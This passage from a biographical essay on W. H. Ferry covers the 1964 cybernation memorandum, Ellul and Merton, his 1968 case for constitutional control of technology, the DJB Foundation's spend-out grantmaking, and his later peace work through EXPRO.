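### If machines could do most work

The memorandum also claims that if machines can do most work more cheaply than people, jobs will no longer give most people a living. The boom of the 1960s, with full employment in 1969, is not evidence for or against this claim, because the computers of 1964 could do only a small part of what workers did.

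Cunningham's argument about robots does not refute this claim. He assumed that people would still want things that robots could not fully supply, and where that is true there will be paid work. But the committee was worried about machines that could supply almost everything people wanted. People might still find paid work then, but the problem would be low wages. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had warned that anyone who competes with an automatic machine must accept the economic conditions of slave labour, and Cunningham quoted this warning without answering it.

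A guaranteed income is not the only way to share the machines' output, however. The output would still belong to somebody, so it could also be shared by spreading ownership of the machines. The lawyer Louis Kelso was already arguing for this, but the committee left it out of its programme, apart from asking unions to seek a say in how their pension funds invested. A guaranteed income also leaves people dependent on whoever controls the government. Theobald saw this danger and wanted a constitutional right to an income that no agency or court could suspend, but the memorandum has no such safeguard.

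Martin Ford, in *Rise of the Robots* (2015), argued that the committee had been premature rather than wrong. Wages and productivity rose together in the 1960s, but wages lagged well behind after about 1980. That pattern fits the committee's fear, but weaker unions and foreign competition could also have caused it. The case for an income floor did not depend on which explanation was right. President Nixon proposed a minimum income for families with children in August 1969, when unemployment was 3.5%.

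### Ellul and Thomas Merton

While Ferry was promoting cybernation as a way out of poverty, he was also promoting one of the gloomiest books on technology of the time, *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1954). In it, the French writer Jacques Ellul argued that "technique" was taking over every part of life. He used the word to mean all standard methods for getting a chosen result, in offices and politics as well as in factories. He thought that nobody had planned the spread of technique and that efficiency was crowding out every other purpose.

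Aldous Huxley recommended the French original of Ellul's book to the Center in 1961, and Ferry wrote about it to his friend, the publisher Alfred Knopf. Knopf could not read its difficult French and expected to lose money, but he agreed to publish an English edition, which he called "Knopf's folly". John Wilkinson of the Center translated it, and the Center paid some of the costs. The book came out in 1964, a few months after the memorandum.

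Ferry was eager for Thomas Merton to read it. Merton, a Trappist monk in Kentucky and a widely read religious writer, had corresponded with Ferry for several years. *Disarming discourse* (2022) recounts that Ferry and the publisher James Laughlin helped Merton choose the contributors to *Breakthrough to Peace*, an anthology against nuclear weapons, in 1961–62. Ferry also sent Merton the memorandum. According to Shannon's *Can One be a Contemplative in a Technological Society?*, Merton answered on 23 March 1964, the day after the committee sent it to Johnson. He found it "urgent and clear" but predicted that it would not get the right reactions. In that case, he wrote, people ought to have their heads examined, but he doubted that they would and thought it would change nothing even if they did.

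Oyer (2016) writes in *Ellul and Merton* that Ferry sent the unpublished translation to his friend Merton at the monastery that summer. Merton did not have the energy for a manuscript, since he did much of his reading while walking outside. When the printed book arrived in October, he read it at once and called it "full of firecrackers" in a journal entry of 29 October, which the Thomas Merton Center reproduces.

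In November Merton held a retreat at the monastery for peace activists, among them the Berrigan brothers, both Catholic priests, and A. J. Muste, who had signed the memorandum. He invited Ferry and asked him to expand on Ellul's main points. The two men talked at length about the book, and technology took up much of the first day. In his notes for the meeting, Merton described the problem as the rule that "what can be done must be done". Ferry made the same complaint about the airlines and their jets.

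Merton was less convinced by Ellul than Ferry might have hoped. Within a week of opening the book, he wrote that Ellul was too pessimistic, though not unreasonably so. When he prepared a lecture on technology in 1966, he copied out Ellul's claim that technology was progressing without decisive human intervention and wrote "(Debatable)" beside it. Ferry also needed to disagree with Ellul on this point, because he wanted the public to take control of technology, which is possible only if people can still intervene.

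### Must the Constitution change?

Ferry discussed controlling technology in "Tonic and Toxic Technology" (1967), whose title implies that some technology does good. His tone was harsher in "Must We Rewrite the Constitution to Control Technology?", an essay published in the Saturday Review on 2 March 1968. "Technology is the villain," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Trying to Control a Future We Never Get Right*.

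His first example was privacy, which he called "a goner". Electronic eavesdropping had grown out of communications research, and people had welcomed it as a short cut to controlling crime. He also wrote about ruined lakes and rivers, the noise of jets, and children born without limbs after their mothers had taken the drug thalidomide. In each case, he argued, the authorities had not intervened until the damage was almost beyond repair. He wanted new technologies to be justified before they were introduced, and he believed this would require measures the Constitution did not allow. He argued for amending it because the founders had tried to break up arbitrary power, and technology was again giving such power to the people who ran it.

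Four years earlier, Ferry had signed a memorandum calling for the "planned expansion" of cybernation. Both positions put technology under public direction, and the memorandum had already mentioned dirty air and the risk of a dehumanised society. But in 1964 the committee feared that Americans would fail to share what the machines produced, and it wanted more machines. By 1968 Ferry saw the danger in the technology itself, including harms such as wiretapping and river pollution that a guaranteed income would not address. He wanted the technology's promoters to prove their case before they went ahead.

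Gizmodo objected that Ferry had made the common mistake of treating rapid technical change as new. Railways and electricity had also transformed the country. The objection is historically fair and weakens his claim that technology was unlike any earlier development, though it does not weaken the case for regulation, because Congress had regulated the railways in 1887.

That precedent weakens his constitutional argument, since Congress had needed no amendment. The law didn't need one for most of his own examples either. The Supreme Court had ruled in December 1967, in *Katz v. United States*, that federal agents needed a warrant to listen in on a public telephone booth. American regulators had used existing law to keep thalidomide off the market, through the kind of prior check that Ferry wanted. Within three years of the essay, Congress had passed a strong Clean Air Act and Nixon had set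 up the Environmental Protection Agency. In 1971 Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner.

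## What did Ferry write, fund and organise after 1969?

### A consultant to donors

Ferry was fifty-eight when the Center dismissed him, and he had to create his next job himself. By one account, he hired himself out to ten California philanthropists, who each paid him $6,000 a year for advice. The fees would have totalled about six times the median American family's income in 1970. He had done similar work for Henry Ford II and Paul Hoffman, who also had a great deal of money and wanted advice on how to use it.

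Ferry also kept lecturing. An archive inventory from Hartford International University (2023) lists a Hartford Seminary news release of 2 November 1969 announcing that he would speak on "Is America Becoming a Police State?" The title was milder than his essay of the same year, in which he said that the police state was already here.

One of Ferry's clients was Carol Bernstein, a widow from Scarsdale, New York. She must have become a client after her husband died in August 1970, because she had no fortune to seek advice about before then. Ferry and his first wife divorced in 1972, and he married Carol in 1973.

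Carol Bernstein Ferry (1924–2001) grew up in Portland, Maine, in a family that took little interest in politics. After Wells College she worked for publishers in Manhattan, and in 1953 she married Daniel J. Bernstein, a stockbroker, whose left-wing views she gradually adopted. Bernstein once tried to teach her double-entry bookkeeping from a ledger, but she began to cry, he closed the book, and they never discussed it again. She learned that she had $6 million in a foundation and another $16 million of her own only when she read his will. After an hour and a half of arithmetic, she concluded that she would have to give away $2,000 a day ($730,000 a year, or about 4.6% of the $16 million) just to stop her wealth from growing.

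### The DJB Foundation

Bernstein had created the DJB Foundation in the late 1940s to hold money inherited from his father until he decided what to do with it. He later made a fortune of his own, largely by betting on Japanese shares. After a trip to Cuba in 1960, he and Carol spoke warmly of the revolution there. He lost many of his Jewish clients when Castro became friendly with the Arab states, and had to rebuild his business. During the Vietnam War he spent more than $1 million on newspaper advertisements against it. In one from 1968, over 550 student leaders declared that they would refuse to serve.

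Accounts of the foundation's size range from about $5 million to $18 million. Ferry's biographer says Bernstein left it about $5 million, on top of the roughly $100,000 it already held. Carol remembered $6 million when an archivist interviewed the couple in 1994. Investment gains or rounding in her memory could explain the small difference. The $18 million figure is almost certainly wrong. The account that gives it also says the Ferrys set out to give away $6 million, and it probably combines the foundation's money with Carol's private fortune. The best estimate is between $5 million and $6 million, and the biographer's figure is better supported for the bequest itself.

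Carol first tried to give the money away alone, without much success. She then brought in three others: Stephen Abrams, the Bernsteins' longtime accountant; Robert S. Browne, a black economist concerned with the survival of black farmers; and Ferry. They planned to spend all the money within ten years and did so in about four and a half.

According to the class obituary in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, Ferry sat on the foundation's board from 1970 until he died. If so, he stayed on the board for some twenty years after the foundation had given away its capital. Most of the couple's later gifts must have come from Carol's own funds, although short accounts of his life tend to credit the foundation. The entry *Ferry, Carol Bernstein* in the archival database SNAC says the couple gave away much of "their personal wealth", mostly to groups concerned with war, racism, poverty and injustice. The wealth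 was originally hers, and Ferry mainly contributed his judgement and his many contacts.

### Small cheques and large ones

The board preferred to give small grants to individuals and local groups. Its members believed a large sum could "corrupt and distort" a group's aims, whereas a few hundred dollars might be enough to start something or keep it going. Many recipients got $200 or less. The Ferrys later followed the same rule with Carol's money and rarely wrote a cheque for more than two or three thousand dollars. They often paid for rent and living expenses, because other donors liked to fund projects and left groups short of money for everything else.

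However, small grants cannot account for most of the foundation's spending. Even at $3,000 each, spending $5 million would have taken nearly 1,700 grants, or about one a day for four and a half years. Much of the money must have gone to the few organisations the board supported on a larger scale, including the Interreligious Foundation for Community Organization, the Youth Project and San Francisco's Young Adult Projects. The first two passed money on to local organisers, so the four-member board could reach many small groups without finding and judging each one.

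The couple regularly used Carol's own funds to support the American Civil Liberties Union Foundation and the Center for Constitutional Rights, whose lawyers took civil-rights cases. They also supported the Fund for Peace; the Africa Fund, which backed the struggle against apartheid; and the Emergency Land Fund, which helped black farmers in the South keep their land. Some of these larger gifts exceeded $25,000 a year, and the Ferrys made them only to groups with budgets big enough to absorb the money.

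Because tax law restricts what a foundation may give to political lobbying, Carol also paid for such work with personal cheques, which she called "regular money".

### Should a foundation spend itself out of existence?

Carol said she wanted to spend the capital because the board could know the needs of the present but not those of the future, and because she felt better as the money disappeared. Abrams and the others also hoped that other foundations would copy them. Julius Rosenwald, the head of Sears, Roebuck, had already required his own fund to spend all its capital, and it closed in 1948. But most large foundations, including the Ford Foundation, kept their capital and gave away only part of what it earned.

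The DJB board gave away more than $1 million a year, whereas an endowment of the same size paying out 5% would have provided between $250,000 and $300,000. The faster spending mattered a great deal to the anti-war groups, because money that arrived after 1975 could not have helped to end the war. It also mattered to farmers who lost their land, because they could not expect to buy it back with a grant made 20 years later.

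Defenders of endowments answer that some problems take decades to solve. The Rockefeller Foundation worked on yellow fever for about twenty years before its scientists developed a successful vaccine. An endowed institution can also ignore its critics, as Ferry knew. The Fund for the Republic could defy Congress because it already had its $15 million. Once the Center had spent most of that money, Hutchins had to court rich donors.

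Carol's point about the future is also an argument against spending out, since people who do not know what they will need usually keep something in reserve. Spending out makes more sense if new donors will come along to deal with later problems. Yet the couple said that they funded "things that no one else would fund", and if that was true, their grantees had no other funder when the foundation closed.

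The Ferrys avoided this difficulty because Carol had a second, larger fortune. When the foundation's money ran out, she and Ferry went on supporting many of the same groups. They were also willing to support Browne's Twenty-First Century Foundation, which he had set up as a lasting endowment for black communities, so they did not object to endowments on principle. Their experience is good evidence that a small board can give money away quickly, but only weak evidence that a donor can close a foundation without harming those who depend on it. Carol kept giving after Ferry's death, in dwindling amounts. In 2001, with terminal cancer, she chose to end her own life and left an obituary she had written, in which she argued for the right to a doctor's help in dying.

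### What it was like to be funded by the Ferrys

The couple often chose recipients by skimming newspapers, and they sent cheques to people who had not asked for money. One was a doctor who ran a clinic in a small, poor, all-black neighbourhood. He had never heard of the Ferrys when their first cheque arrived, and they supported him for several years.

Peter Montague, who ran the Environmental Research Foundation, recalled in his memoir of Ferry in Rachel's Environment & Health Weekly that he had telephoned from New Mexico to thank Ferry for $1,000 that had come "out of the blue". Ferry cut him off and said that he should be thanking Montague: "You are the ones doing the work." Montague had never met a funder who saw the relationship that way. The Ferrys supported his work on and off for twenty years, and sent clippings, books, questions and challenges along with the cheques.

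Montague wrote as a grateful grantee, a few months after losing a friend, and Carol was still making grants. These are reasons to discount his praise of Ferry's character somewhat. His account of the unrequested cheque is more reliable, because it matches what the couple told their interviewer about how they gave.

Ferry shaped what his grantees did as well as paying for it, even when his grants were small. In his memoir, Montague credited Ferry with focusing his organisation on "fundamentals" and with showing him that corporations lay at the centre of the country's problems, an argument Ferry had been making since 1960. Montague clearly welcomed the influence, but it is also hard for a group to ignore questions from a donor who may give again.

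### Thompson and European Nuclear Disarmament

In the 1980s Ferry gave much of his attention to nuclear weapons. Ward says he supported the English historian E. P. Thompson "with friendship and money". Thompson was a leading figure in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), Britain's main movement against nuclear weapons. According to CND's *60 faces e p thompson*, Thompson wrote *Protest and Survive*, a parody of the government's advice on living through a nuclear attack, and helped to write the 1980 appeal that founded European Nuclear Disarmament.

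The appeal called for the removal of nuclear weapons from both eastern and western Europe. Thompson linked peace activists in the west with those in the east, where independent campaigners risked prison. This made his movement unpopular with communist governments, which preferred to deal with their own official peace committees. Ferry, whose critics had earlier called him soft on Communism, was helping people who annoyed both the Soviet and American governments.

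### EXPRO

Ferry also created EXPRO, the Exploratory Project on the Conditions of Peace, to get Americans to think about what would have to replace the arms race. It had twenty-three members from universities and civic organisations, and published monographs on hunger, poverty, nuclear weapons and development in the Third World. Penn Libraries date the group to 1984, as does Martin (1995), an Australian social scientist who reviewed its main book for the journal *Social Anarchism*. One short biography gives 1974, which is probably a slip.

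That book was *Conditions of Peace* (1991), edited by Michael Shuman and Julia Sweig, with seven main authors. The group wanted to break through the "strictures that the Cold War had placed upon political imagination". The book argued that security depends on the environment and on communities as well as on armies, and that military spending could go to better uses. Robert Borosage, who had run the left-wing Institute for Policy Studies for much of the 1980s, wanted nations to settle conflicts long before they turned violent. Arjun Makhijani blamed capitalism for the existing system of war and proposed international controls on multinational corporations, since no community could enforce them alone.

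Martin found the authors "eminently sensible" but thought they had missed the main cause of war. He argued that modern wars come from a world divided into states, and that the EXPRO authors kept trying to persuade or pressure states into behaving better. In places they wrote what governments should do without explaining what would make them do it. He also complained that the book concentrated on the United States, when opposition to war might grow more easily in poorer or less powerful countries.

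Martin's claim about states goes too far. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and have since become close partners while remaining states, and EXPRO was right to ask what had changed in their relations. Martin's other two criticisms are stronger. Ferry had been leaving the means to "the technicians" since the 1960s, and his group sometimes had the same weakness. The book also concentrated on America, although the Cold War in Europe ended largely because of Mikhail Gorbachev and the crowds in eastern European cities. Ferry had seen the importance of eastern Europe when he backed Thompson, but the book gave it little attention.

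EXPRO had earlier offered activists some practical help by publishing Robert Irwin's *Building a Peace System* (1989), a 322-page manual for study groups. Irwin had spent seven years with a Philadelphia group that trained people in nonviolent action. The manual has thirteen chapters of readings, on subjects from arms control to strategy, with instructions for running the meetings on equal terms. Martin reviewed this book too, in Nonviolence Today's *Building a peace system* (1991). He was much more enthusiastic about it, although he again noted that most of the readings were by Americans.

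In 1987 Ferry organised another effort, Citizens for Peace Treaty. That December, Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to scrap their medium-range missiles. These included the American missiles whose planned deployment in Europe had helped prompt the 1980 appeal.

### Last writings and death

Ferry wrote less for the public in these years than he had at the Center. His main literary project was *Letters from Tom* (1983), a selection of letters his friend Thomas Merton had sent him between 1961 and 1968. Ferry edited the book, and a small press in Scarsdale published it.

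Ferry still made shocking proposals. Ward says that he promoted televised executions as the best way to fight the death penalty, presumably because he expected viewers to be revolted. But when a public hanging in Owensboro, Kentucky, drew about 20,000 people in 1936, the embarrassed state moved its hangings out of public view and did not abolish them.

At seventy-five Ferry wrote a "progress report" on himself. He saw a planet growing more desperate, with "no interest in peace, except among 95% of the world's people", but he meant to continue under his lifelong motto, "Don't let the bastards get away with it." His class obituary called him a zealot for disarmament, peace and racial justice who doubted he would see any of them achieved.

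Ferry died of Parkinson's disease in Scarsdale on 30 September 1995, aged eighty-four. Carol, four children and two stepchildren survived him. About two hundred people attended a memorial gathering on 24 October, some of them standing. Borosage, who had known Ferry for twenty years, read from Edna St. Vincent Millay's "Dirge Without Music" and called him a great teacher "without a classroom".
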